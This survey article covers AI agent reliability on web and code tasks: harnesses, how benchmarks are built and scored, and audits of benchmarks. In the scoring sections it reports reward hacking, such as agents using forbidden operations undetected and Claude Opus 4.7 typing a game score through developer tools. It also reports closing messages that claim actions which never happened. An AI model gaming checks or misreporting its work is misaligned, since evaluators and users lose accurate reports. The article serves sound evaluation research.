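# Reliability of AI agents on web browsing and code execution tasks

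## How an agent browses the web and how it runs code

AI agents have for years done better at tasks they complete by writing and running code than at tasks they complete on websites, though the gap has narrowed. It is hard to tell how much of the gap came from the web itself, because tests of web use and tests of coding usually differ in several ways.

### The loop and the harness

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model receives a goal and some view of the computer's current state, and it outputs an action. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result. This repeats until the model outputs a closing message instead of an action. The harness also supplies the instructions and the list of permitted actions, and it keeps a record of what has happened so far.

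*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model produces text that requests a shell command, for instance one that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command on the model's behalf, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens (word fragments) at once, so in a long job the harness eventually has to replace the history with a shorter version. Google documents the same cycle for agents that work through a screen, where a screenshot takes the place of the command's output.

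A test score therefore measures a model and its harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Two companies can test the same model and report different scores because one harness allows more steps or returns clearer error messages.

### What a web agent observes and does

A web agent can observe a page as a screenshot, as text, or as both. The text gives the page's structure, either as the DOM (document object model) or as the shorter accessibility tree. The DOM is the browser's full tree of everything on the page, including much that visitors never see. The accessibility tree, which browsers also provide to screen readers for blind users, lists the links, buttons and text boxes with their roles, labels and a few properties. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a widely used test environment for web agents, offers screenshots, the DOM and the accessibility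 tree.

An agent browsing the web can click, type, hover, scroll, press a key, switch tabs or go to an address, as a person would. This list of actions has hardly changed, and *EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark of business software, uses nearly the same one.

How an agent clicks depends on how it observes the page. An agent that works from a screenshot has to output a position in pixels, and researchers call the skill of turning "the Save button" into the right position visual grounding. The harness, the software that runs the model, can also cause misses. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for its screen-control software, warns that clicks will land consistently to one side if the harness shrinks the screenshots without scaling the coordinates back up. An agent that reads the page structure instead picks an element by its number. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the page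 text contains "[1582] Add to Cart" and the action is a click on 1582.

Anthropic's *Browser use tool* recommends element references wherever the accessibility tree is usable, because they still work after layout shifts that would make a pixel position wrong. It recommends coordinates as a fallback for content the tree often omits, such as interfaces drawn on a canvas, embedded video, and frames from other sites. References expire once the page changes materially, and the agent then has to read the page again.

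According to Anthropic's browser documentation, reading a page's accessibility tree often uses fewer tokens than taking a screenshot. Anthropic's guide to evaluations says that reading the DOM uses more tokens than taking a screenshot. These statements can both be right, because a filtered accessibility tree is far smaller than a full DOM. "Reads the page structure" is therefore too vague a description for comparing two web agents. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, March 2026) reviewed 87 agents and found the field moving from text towards images.

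After each action the agent gets a fresh view of the page and must work out from it whether the action succeeded. Some harnesses help by reporting errors. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes a common framework that returns the last action's error message with every observation. In one of its examples, an agent tries to click a search button that an auto-complete menu is covering, and the next observation includes the error. A click by pixel position on the same spot would hit the menu and raise no error. Anthropic warns that its models sometimes assume an action succeeded without checking, and suggests instructing them to take a screenshot after each step and assess it.

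### What a code-based agent observes and does

A code-based agent sends and receives text. It outputs a command or a short program and gets back whatever the program printed, any error message, and an exit code, which by convention is zero if the program finished normally. Willison, a software developer, described the routine in 2025 as writing some code, running it, inspecting the result, and editing the code and trying again if there are errors.

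*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) treats screen-based and code-based agents as two versions of one control loop, but describes commands as far more consequential than clicks and harder to reverse. A screenshot carries more information than an exit code, but an exit code is much easier to interpret. Still, an exit code shows only that a program ran, and a program that cancels the wrong orders will usually exit with zero too.

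### One job, done both ways

A shop's staff might ask an agent to cancel every unpaid order older than 30 days on the shop's administration site. In this example, 40 orders qualify and the agent has already logged in. A step is any response in which the model outputs an action, excluding the closing message.

The on-screen example assumes that the site lists 20 orders per page, has no way to cancel several at once, requires confirmation for each cancellation, and keeps cancelled orders in the list until someone reapplies the filter. It also assumes that the harness attaches a new screenshot to every result, so the agent needs no extra step to see the page.

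An agent can do this task with code if the shop has an API (application programming interface), a set of addresses where a program can request data or changes without going through the web pages. In this example, one address returns the orders that match a status and a date, and another cancels a single order. Wix, a company that hosts online shops, offers a real version of the second, called *CancelOrder*.

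| Part of the job | Steps by screen | Steps by code |
|---|---|---|
| Find the orders | 5: open the order list, open the filter, set the status, set the date, apply | 2: read the API's documentation, run the query |
| Cancel them | 160: open, cancel, confirm and go back, for each of 40 orders | 1: run a loop over the results |
| Turn to the second page | 1 | 0 |
| Check that none remain | 1: apply the filter again | 1: run the query again |
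| Total | 167 | 4 |

The loop still sends 40 cancellation requests to the shop, but the model writes the instruction once and the computer repeats it. When the model works through the screen, it has to produce every repetition itself. The 167 steps also add about 170,000 to 300,000 tokens of images, based on Anthropic's figure of roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens per screenshot.

These totals depend heavily on the assumptions. Anthropic's tool lets a model send several actions in one response. Sending the four clicks for each order together reduces 167 responses to 47, but the number of clicks stays the same and the model no longer looks at the screen between them. A step count can refer to clicks or to responses, so comparing counts requires knowing which one each uses.

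The site's design matters even more. Adobe's documentation for its Commerce shop software shows an order list with tick boxes and a "Cancel" command that applies to every ticked order, and Adobe's *Admin grid controls* explains how to change the number of records per page. On such a site, the agent could filter the list, show more orders per page, tick them all, cancel them, confirm and check the result in about 11 steps. It would be unwise to skip the check, because Adobe's *MDVA-43167* patches a fault in several versions of the software that kept bulk actions from applying across multiple pages when a user selected all orders.

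Four steps is also a low figure for code. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave agents API access to the WebArena sites, which people had mostly used to test browsing until then. In a sample of 100 tasks, the ones an API could solve needed 2.1 API calls on average. But the agent averaged 7.8 steps per task, because it spent most of them looking up documentation, fixing its errors and checking its output.

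In their published example, which is close to the order job, the task was to count one user's commits (saved changes) in a software project. The browsing agent logged in, found the list, scrolled until it had used up its 15 steps, and concluded that the user had made none. The API agent completed the task with three lines of Python. A step limit would also make the screen-based agent fail the order job, however well it clicked, if a developer copied Anthropic's or OpenAI's sample code unchanged. By default, Anthropic's code stops after 10 rounds and OpenAI's stops after 20.

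Most jobs involve less repetition than this one, and the usual difference in steps is much smaller. *CoAct-1* (2025) added a code-writing component to a screen-based agent and averaged 10.15 steps on a set of desktop tasks, against 15 for a comparable agent without it. On phone tasks chosen to suit commands, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found that command-line agents took roughly half as many steps. It also found that their lead in success rate was smallest on bulk operations, since repeated taps eventually complete the task. The 160 repetitive steps in the table are therefore inefficient but not necessarily difficult.

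The shorter route, a script, is riskier in one respect. If the agent gets the date wrong while working on screen, it cancels one wrong order at a time, and it or a person watching might notice. If it makes the same mistake in a script, it cancels all the wrong orders within seconds.

### Task, interface and environment

"Web versus code" runs together three separate things.

The task is the outcome someone wants, which here is to have the old unpaid orders cancelled. The interface is what the agent uses to observe and act, either a screen with mouse and keyboard or commands and programs. The environment is where the actions take effect, which may be a live website or a closed sandbox that a tester can reset.

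The order job shows that an agent can do the same task through different interfaces. Developers choose the interface when they build the harness, and OpenAI's documentation includes a mixed option in which the model writes code that operates the browser. Other agents switch between interfaces during a task. In one run from *OS-Helix* (2026), the agent uses code to find the students in a spreadsheet who have not paid tuition, then returns to the screen to fill in the recipients of an email. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) presents what it calls a GUI agent, yet 40.7% of that agent's actions on OSWorld-Verified, a standard set of desktop tasks, were command-line actions. A "computer-use agent" may therefore earn its score partly by doing a lot of the work in code.

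An agent can't always choose between browsing and calling an API. The shop sites in Song and colleagues' study shared an API with 556 endpoints (separate functions that a program can call), but none for reading or deleting product reviews. An agent that combined API calls with browsing deleted the negative reviews of one product, while the API-only and browsing-only agents both failed. Many sites have no usable API. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* lists working through "a portal that has no connector" as one use for an agent's browser.

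The environment also varies independently. Zhou and colleagues ran copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management site on their own machines, with scripts to reset each one to the same starting state. They avoided live sites because those change without notice and may ask visitors to prove they are human. Copies make comparisons between agents fairer, but they remove some of what makes the web hard. Coding tests normally have a stable environment too, which Anthropic lists among the usual requirements for a good test. A code-based agent that calls a live shop's API loses some of that stability and may run into an expired key or a limit on requests.

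A typical headline comparison is between an agent that clicks through an online shop and an agent that repairs a program in a sandbox. These differ in task and interface, and often in environment. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing evaluations for varying the applications, starting states, checks and permitted actions all at once, which makes it impossible to tell which of these caused a difference in scores. To measure the effect of the interface, a tester has to keep the goal, starting state and final check the same and change only how the agent acts.

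### Finding information and carrying out transactions

A web task may require an agent to find information and return an answer, or to change the state of a website, for instance by placing an order or editing a setting. A single "browsing" score can easily hide the difference between these two kinds of task.

An agent that only has to find public information may not need to operate a browser. Anthropic describes its search and page-fetching tools as the lighter choice for that purpose. Finding private information can require operating a site even when nothing on it changes. One WebArena question, for example, asks when the user last bought shampoo, which sends the agent through a logged-in account and its order history. A high score on questions about the open web is weak evidence that an agent can look up information in an account, and weaker evidence that it can make changes there, such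 as cancelling 40 orders.

Transactions also need a different check. The agent's closing message or a confirmation page may indicate success, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether the order exists in the site's database. A mistaken transaction has effects outside the test. OpenAI advises developers to keep users in control of purchases, destructive changes and other actions that are hard to reverse. For the order job, that could mean the user approves a list of 40 orders all at once or approves each order separately.

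## How tests of code-execution tasks are built and scored

In most tests of code-execution tasks, the agent works inside an isolated copy of a computer. When it stops, a program checks the result using tests the agent has not seen. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task in Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of command-line tasks, as having a written instruction, an environment, a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows one valid way to do the task. A tester could turn the order job, cancelling every unpaid order older than 30 days, into this kind of test.

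### Building a test step by step

The tester first needs a task whose outcome a program can check. For its third version, Terminal-Bench requested realistic and valuable tasks that an agent could complete from the command line and a program could verify. It also aimed for the best models to solve at most 30% of the tasks at release, so a low score on a new benchmark partly reflects how its makers picked the tasks. The order job qualifies because its outcome is a set of database records. A tactful email to the affected customers would be much harder to check.

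Testers then fix the starting state, usually in a container. A container packages software with the files and settings it needs, and a tester can start any number of identical copies. For the order job, it would hold the shop's software, its API and a database of perhaps 500 orders, 40 of which qualify. The other 460 should include near misses, such as a paid order from 45 days ago and an unpaid one from 29 days ago. The tester also has to fix the date inside the container, because otherwise more orders will qualify every day. External software can also change after a task is written. *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, by Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark, describes a revision that fixed 28 of 89 tasks, some of them for this reason.

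The instruction might read: "Cancel every unpaid order older than 30 days. The API documentation is in the docs folder." This doesn't specify whether a part-paid order counts as unpaid, or whether an order's age is counted from the day it was placed or last edited. If the tests accept only one answer, the agent has to be able to find it in the instruction or the documentation.

The tester then writes the hidden tests. The table shows three of them and how they would treat four possible runs.

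| Test | Agent does nothing | Correct script | Script ignores payment | Script ignores dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 qualifying orders are cancelled | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The paid order from 45 days ago is still open | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The unpaid order from 29 days ago is still open | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

A run succeeds only if it passes every test. Without the second test, an agent that cancelled paid orders along with unpaid ones would get full marks.

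Tests on named orders catch only the mistakes the tester thought of. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses a more general check. It copies every table of the database before and after the run, and computes which records the agent added, deleted or modified. The tester specifies the expected changes, which for the order job would be 40 orders whose status changed to "cancelled". Any wrongly cancelled order would show up as a 41st. The tester still has to list the permitted side effects. If the shop's software returns items to stock when someone cancels an order, a rule that nothing else may change would fail every correct solution.

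An agent that can access the tests might read or edit them. Terminal-Bench has therefore run its tests in a separate container since version 3.0, copying the agent's output files into it when the run ends. This also lets testers regrade old runs after they fix a test.

Before any agent attempts the task, the tester confirms that the reference solution passes and an empty one fails. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program it can run but not read. According to *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revision of that benchmark by the vendor Vetto, every test must pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. The order tests don't meet that standard because two of them pass when the agent does nothing, but the set as a whole still fails an idle agent. Terminal-Bench 3.0 adds trial runs by an agent that deliberately cheats. A passing reference solution shows only that the tests accept one correct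 solution, and the audits described below found many tests that rejected other correct solutions.

The last step is to set limits. ProgramBench allows 1,000 steps and six hours. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, which its developers chose after running the tasks with far more time and computing power than necessary. Leading models now rarely run out of time, though they can still run out of tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its run of the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes failed by exceeding its maximum output. Ten minutes would be plenty for the order job. With a limit of a few seconds, the result would depend mostly on how quickly the model's servers respond.

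### What the main tests ask of an agent

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether agents can repair real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task pairs an issue (a report of a fault or a request for a change) with the pull request (a set of code changes submitted to the project) that resolved it. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that one group of hidden tests fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed, while another group, which checks for damage elsewhere, passes both before and after. The order tests in the table fall into the same two groups.

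OpenAI found that many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair and had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems. The 500 that passed review became SWE-bench Verified, the standard coding test from 2024 until early 2026. SWE-bench Pro came later and has longer, more realistic tasks, 731 of which are public.

Terminal-Bench, currently at version 4.0, covers a wider range of command-line work, including system administration, security, data science and model training. The release dates and task counts below come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*.

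| Version | Released | Tasks | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks, with better checks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New, harder tasks from more kinds of work |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Repairs to 19 tasks, removal of 8, longer time limits |

The developers replaced version 2.1 because agents were routinely solving many of its tasks and the top scores had become close. Version 4.0 mostly corrected faults in 3.0. It dropped eight tasks, including two that every recent model solved every time, two that models refused to attempt and two whose solutions had become public.

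A Terminal-Bench score is hard to interpret without its version number. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. Under the current numbering, testers have to rerun their agents when the first digit changes, but only regrade the old runs when the second digit changes.

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, built HCAST and RE-Bench, which compare agents with human experts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 97 HCAST tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The tasks take a person between about a minute and about 30 hours, and all can be solved by editing text through a shell. Paid professionals did most of the tasks in the same environment as the agents, with their screens recorded and bonuses for success and speed. A task's length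 is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, and METR uses these lengths to compute time horizons.

RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a training script run as fast as possible without changing its behavior. Human experts had eight hours to get the best score they could. In the time-horizon work, an agent succeeds only if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours.

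These human times depend on whom METR timed. On a handful of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. For the longest tasks, most of the times are estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 update, expanded the combined set to 228 tasks, 31 of which should take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31.

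Kwa and colleagues also list ways in which their tasks are easier than real work. Few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, and the environment typically changes only when the agent changes it.

### How the scores can mislead

Tests can reject correct work. In a February 2026 article, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three separate problems, although the issue describes only one.

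The 59.4% applies to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model struggled with them. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full 500, since the audit left out the other 362. Even this minimum is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated earlier.

Tests can also be too loose and accept incomplete work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement five months earlier. An automated review judged 27.4% of the public tasks broken, and human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. The engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that missed part of the requested work. The best models had by then scored 80.3%. Failing every broken task would have kept their scores below 73%, so they must have passed some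 of them. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

A model can pass an unfair test if it saw the answer during training. SWE-bench tasks come from public code that many AI developers use for training. OpenAI had a model question three others about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and each of the three reproduced the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. In its reasoning on one of these tasks, it recalled the project's release notes, which mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the issue did not ask for. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of such recall in SWE-bench Pro.

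An agent with internet access may be able to look up an answer it doesn't remember. Terminal-Bench allows internet access but tells agents not to search for solutions, an instruction its developers call surprisingly effective. METR keeps most HCAST tasks private.

Agents sometimes pass the tests without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In the order job, an agent with access to the database could write "cancelled" into 40 records without going through the shop's API. All three tests in the table would pass, but the shop would not return the items to stock or notify the customers. In one RE-Bench problem, agents must build a language model without certain mathematical operations. Kwa and colleagues report that agents sometimes use the forbidden operations indirectly, in ways the automatic scorer can't detect. In its January 2026 update, METR removed 15 tasks and revised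 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to reward-hack.

Finally, a test stops being informative once most agents pass it. Fable 5 led the older Claude Opus 4.8 by only 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but by 12.7 points on version 3.0. METR says its expanded set has relatively few tasks that the latest models fail. When scores are high, faulty tasks can account for much of the remaining failure rate. OpenAI began its audit of SWE-bench Verified when the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

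Some of these faults lower scores and others raise them, so a coding score can't be corrected by a fixed amount. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish the results of its audits, its checks for leaked solutions and any requirements that its tests rely on but its instructions omit. It also asks for a second score covering only the cleaner tasks, which would be the most useful of these proposals to someone comparing two agents.

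### Code that passes and code that people can use

Even a fair test may check only part of what a developer wants. In August 2025 METR compared automatic tests with a full review on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The original developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the developers' tests. It passed those tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

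METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and found that none could be merged as is. Four had passed all the hidden tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three broke the project's formatting or typing rules. One had a bug in its core functionality that the hidden tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the passing submissions usable, about a third of the time the original work took.

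There were only four submissions, and METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers, judged them. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and the agent used a basic harness.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) addresses some of these objections with a larger study. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR used that figure as its baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points below the automatic ones, and they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

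The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and suggests that better instructions might close much of it. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for agents from late 2026.

The gap also matters less for some code-execution tasks. Much of the reviewers' criticism was that the code would be hard to maintain. Nobody has to maintain a script that runs once to cancel 40 orders, and a thorough check of the shop's database would cover most of what the owner cares about.

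## How tests of web tasks are built and scored

A web test needs the same parts as a coding test: an instruction, a starting state, and a verifier, which determines whether the run succeeded. But a coding test runs in a container the tester controls, while a website usually belongs to someone else, who can change it at any time and won't let the tester look at its database. So the tester first has to decide where the agent will browse, and that choice limits how the tester can check what the agent did.

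### Copies, live sites and offline tests

WebArena tests agents on 812 tasks using copies of websites. Zhou and colleagues built these copies from open-source software that many real sites run on, and filled them with data from real sites. Because the tester owns the database, tasks can include changing data, and an order placed by mistake harms nobody.

The main drawback of testing on copied websites is limited variety, since few teams can rebuild a modern website in full. The newer *WebArena-Pro* has 300 tasks on 20 hosted applications, which is large for this kind of test but still covers very little of the web. Copies also need upkeep. *Surfer 2* (2025) had to repair WebArena's map site by hand, and *Web$hell* (2026) dropped 23 of WebArena's 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data they need could not be downloaded.

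For Online-Mind2Web, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) collected 300 tasks on 136 popular live websites, where agents meet real layouts and pop-ups. Live sites change, so tasks can expire. When the researchers checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older set, 47% had become impossible or had outdated reference solutions. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, they promise to replace expired Online-Mind2Web tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. That keeps the test usable, but scores from different dates may come from slightly different tasks. They also left out sites with strong protection against bots, so the test is somewhat easier than the live web.

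Many transactions also can't be tested on live sites. On a real shop's site, each attempt at the order job from the earlier sections would cancel 40 customers' orders.

An "offline" test can mean two things. The original Mind2Web was offline because it used saved pages. Each site was only partly saved, so an agent can't explore and can only follow the path that a person recorded. OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, has an offline subset of tasks that work without internet access. In these tasks, the agent still operates working software, and no outside website can change the task or supply a leaked answer.

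*WebAnything* (2026) aims to combine the variety of live sites with the safety of copies by automatically rebuilding real websites. Its software works from what a browser can observe, so it can only infer a shop's hidden rules, such as when to return cancelled items to stock.

### The main tests

| Test | Tasks | Where the agent works | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | Hosted copies of websites | The agent's answer or the site's final state |
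| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 136 live websites | People, or a model that reads the trajectory |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | The live web | A short reference answer |
| OSWorld | 369 | A desktop in a virtual machine | Scripts that inspect the result |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | A desktop and 31 hosted websites | About 27 checkpoints per task |

BrowseComp questions have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the questions and confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not answer them. The test measures persistent searching, and an agent can do well on it without filling in a form. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that the questions and answers increasingly appear in papers and logs, and provides a version that uses 232 of the questions, with English Wikipedia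 as the only source. Leading models now score similarly on the original test. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists four models with scores between 87.4% and 91.5%.

OSWorld covers desktop work, only some of it in a browser, so its score doesn't measure web tasks alone. A typical task takes a person about two minutes. In July 2025, XLANG Lab, which makes OSWorld, released a repaired version called OSWorld-Verified. The lab says about ten people spent two months checking and addressing more than 300 pieces of feedback. It asks developers to compare new results only with results on the repaired version.

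OSWorld 2.0 followed in June 2026. Its tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced it. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a PDF guide, collect receipts from an email account, match them to bank charges and react to a new email that arrives during the task. If the evidence is incomplete, it should ask a simulated user, a model that answers only from facts the tester gave it. The email, banking and chat sites are copies.

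### Checking an answer, a final state or a trajectory

The simplest verifier compares the agent's answer with a reference. *Surfer 2* counts 45 WebArena tasks that require an exact match and 176 that only require the answer to contain certain text. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, while the looser rule can pass an answer that lists the right item among several wrong ones. WebArena also uses a model to compare some answers. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites a case where the model accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as 63 minutes.

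*WebArena Verified*, a revision of WebArena, replaces text matching with comparisons that account for data type. It also requires agents to return a structured answer with a status code. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation lists separate codes for "not found" and "permission denied", whereas the original test accepted "N/A" for any impossible task.

For a transaction on a hosted copy, the tester can compare the database before and after the run, as in a coding test. In the order job, the verifier would confirm that only the 40 qualifying orders changed and that stock rose only for the cancelled items. It should also check that the outgoing email log contains one cancellation notice for each of the 40 orders.

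On a live site the tester usually can't see the database, so a person or a model has to judge the trajectory (the record of the agent's screenshots and actions). The table below shows four runs of the order job, assuming the answer check tests for the reply "40", the state check covers only order records, and the model judge receives the screenshots and the agent's closing message.

| Run | Right verdict | Answer check | State check | Model judge |
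|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels all 40, replies "All done" | Pass | Fail (wrong) | Pass | Pass |
| Sees "40 results", cancels only the 20 on the first page, replies "40" | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Probably fail |
| Misses one of the 40 confirmation buttons, replies "40" | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Quite possibly pass (wrong) |
| Cancels a paid order, restores it, then does the job and replies "40" | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) | Fail, if it notices |

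Checking the email log would catch the error in the last run, because the customer with the paid order would have received a cancellation notice. A state check can only find errors in the places it looks. Even so, it is the best of these methods for transactions, which is a strong reason to test them on copies of sites. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which trains agents on both synthetic and live sites, reports that its judge for state-changing tasks on synthetic sites is less noisy than its judge for live sites. It uses synthetic sites whenever a task allows it.

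### How often model judges agree with people

Xue and colleagues built a model judge called WebJudge for Online-Mind2Web. It lists the task's requirements, rates each screenshot for relevance, and then uses the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent completed the task. It ignores the agent's closing message, because these messages often describe things that did not happen. Running on OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge matched human judgments on 85.7% of runs, averaged over six agents. The judge from WebVoyager, an older live-site test, uses every screenshot and the closing message, and it matched human judgments on 78.7% of runs.

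Agreement percentages like these can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. If people and a judge each pass 30% of runs at random, they will agree 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. In this example, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (85 − 58) / (100 − 58), or 0.64.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, compared both judges with their own, the Universal Verifier. These are their results on 106 Online-Mind2Web runs that people had labelled:

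| Judge | Kappa | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The older judges were far too lenient, and the new one is somewhat strict. The figures in the last column are imprecise because fewer than 20 of the 106 runs succeeded. The comparison also slightly favors the Universal Verifier, because the people labelling the runs could see the list of criteria it had generated.

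About half of the improvement to 0.58 came from a better model, since WebVoyager's judge reached a kappa of 0.36 when Rosset and colleagues ran it on GPT-5.2. They credit the rest to the Universal Verifier's design. It writes its criteria before it sees the run, so it can't tailor them to what the agent did, and it looks for the best screenshots for each criterion separately. It also searches specifically for side effects, such as an unrequested item in a shopping cart.

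People are an imperfect standard too. In the same study, agreement between pairs of annotators had a kappa of only 0.53 to 0.57. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always because it described a failure they had missed. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where users set their own tasks and watched two agents attempt them, annotators' agreement on correctness was 0.78 on a similar scale. Clearer rules help. *Emergence WebVoyager*, which rewrote the instructions for framing and judging WebVoyager tasks, reports 95.9% agreement between annotators.

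A model judge can also give different verdicts on identical input. *Veritas* (2026) found that the judge of MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, did so on 72 of 500 tasks. A tester who relies on a model judge should label a sample of runs by hand and publish how often the judge passes failed runs and how often it fails successful ones, because the overall rate of agreement with human labels doesn't show whether the judge is lenient or strict.

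### Faulty tasks and inflated scores

Audits of WebArena have mostly found that it scores agents too low. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed 229 of its tasks and found 75 with annotation errors, including ambiguous descriptions, and 59 with faulty evaluation. It expected scores to plateau at around 80% as a result. *Surfer 2* corrected wrong labels in 71 tasks. *WebArena Verified* covers all 812 tasks and reports about 11% fewer false negatives (successes scored as failures) for the agent it tested.

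The effect on a score can be large. Xue and colleagues cite a sample of WebArena runs in which people judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had succeeded 55.1% of the time, while the official rules gave it 30.8%. Gan, He and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, where they checked GPT-5.5's failures on a 165-task subset. In each of four set-ups, they found 9 to 14 successes that the official evaluator had marked as failures, worth 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. They reviewed only failed runs, so their audit could raise the score but not lower it.

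OSWorld-Verified still has similar faults. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two annotators checked runs by hand and found none that the scripts had wrongly passed, but they agreed that 34 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 had succeeded even though the scripts marked them as failures. One script rejected a picture saved as "Mount Huashan.jpg" because its list of allowed names had "Huashan Mountain.jpg" instead.

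Scripts can be lenient too. Of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, *Veritas* found 27 whose official checks accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one, and most of the individual faults made the checks too lenient. The makers of OSWorld 2.0 looked for such loopholes before release. In their example, a task asks for the shortest walking route, and a check that looks only at the places along the way would also accept a driving route. They missed one in a task that requires a minimum score in a browser game, where Claude Opus 4.7 opened the browser's developer tools and typed in a score. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.0, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) reports that the older evaluator passed this run and that the current one gives zero to any run that uses those tools.

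WebVoyager is the best-known case of inflated scores. By early 2025, the developers of OpenAI's Operator and of Browser Use, an open-source agent, had reported success rates close to 90% on it. When Xue and colleagues tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, human judges found that Operator succeeded on 61.3% of tasks and Browser Use on 30.0%. Four of the six scored about 30%, including SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

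"An Illusion of Progress? Assessing the Current State of Web Agents" attributes high scores on WebVoyager to easy tasks as well as a lenient judge. To show how easy the tasks were, the paper tested an agent that could only type a query into Google and open a result. This agent solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

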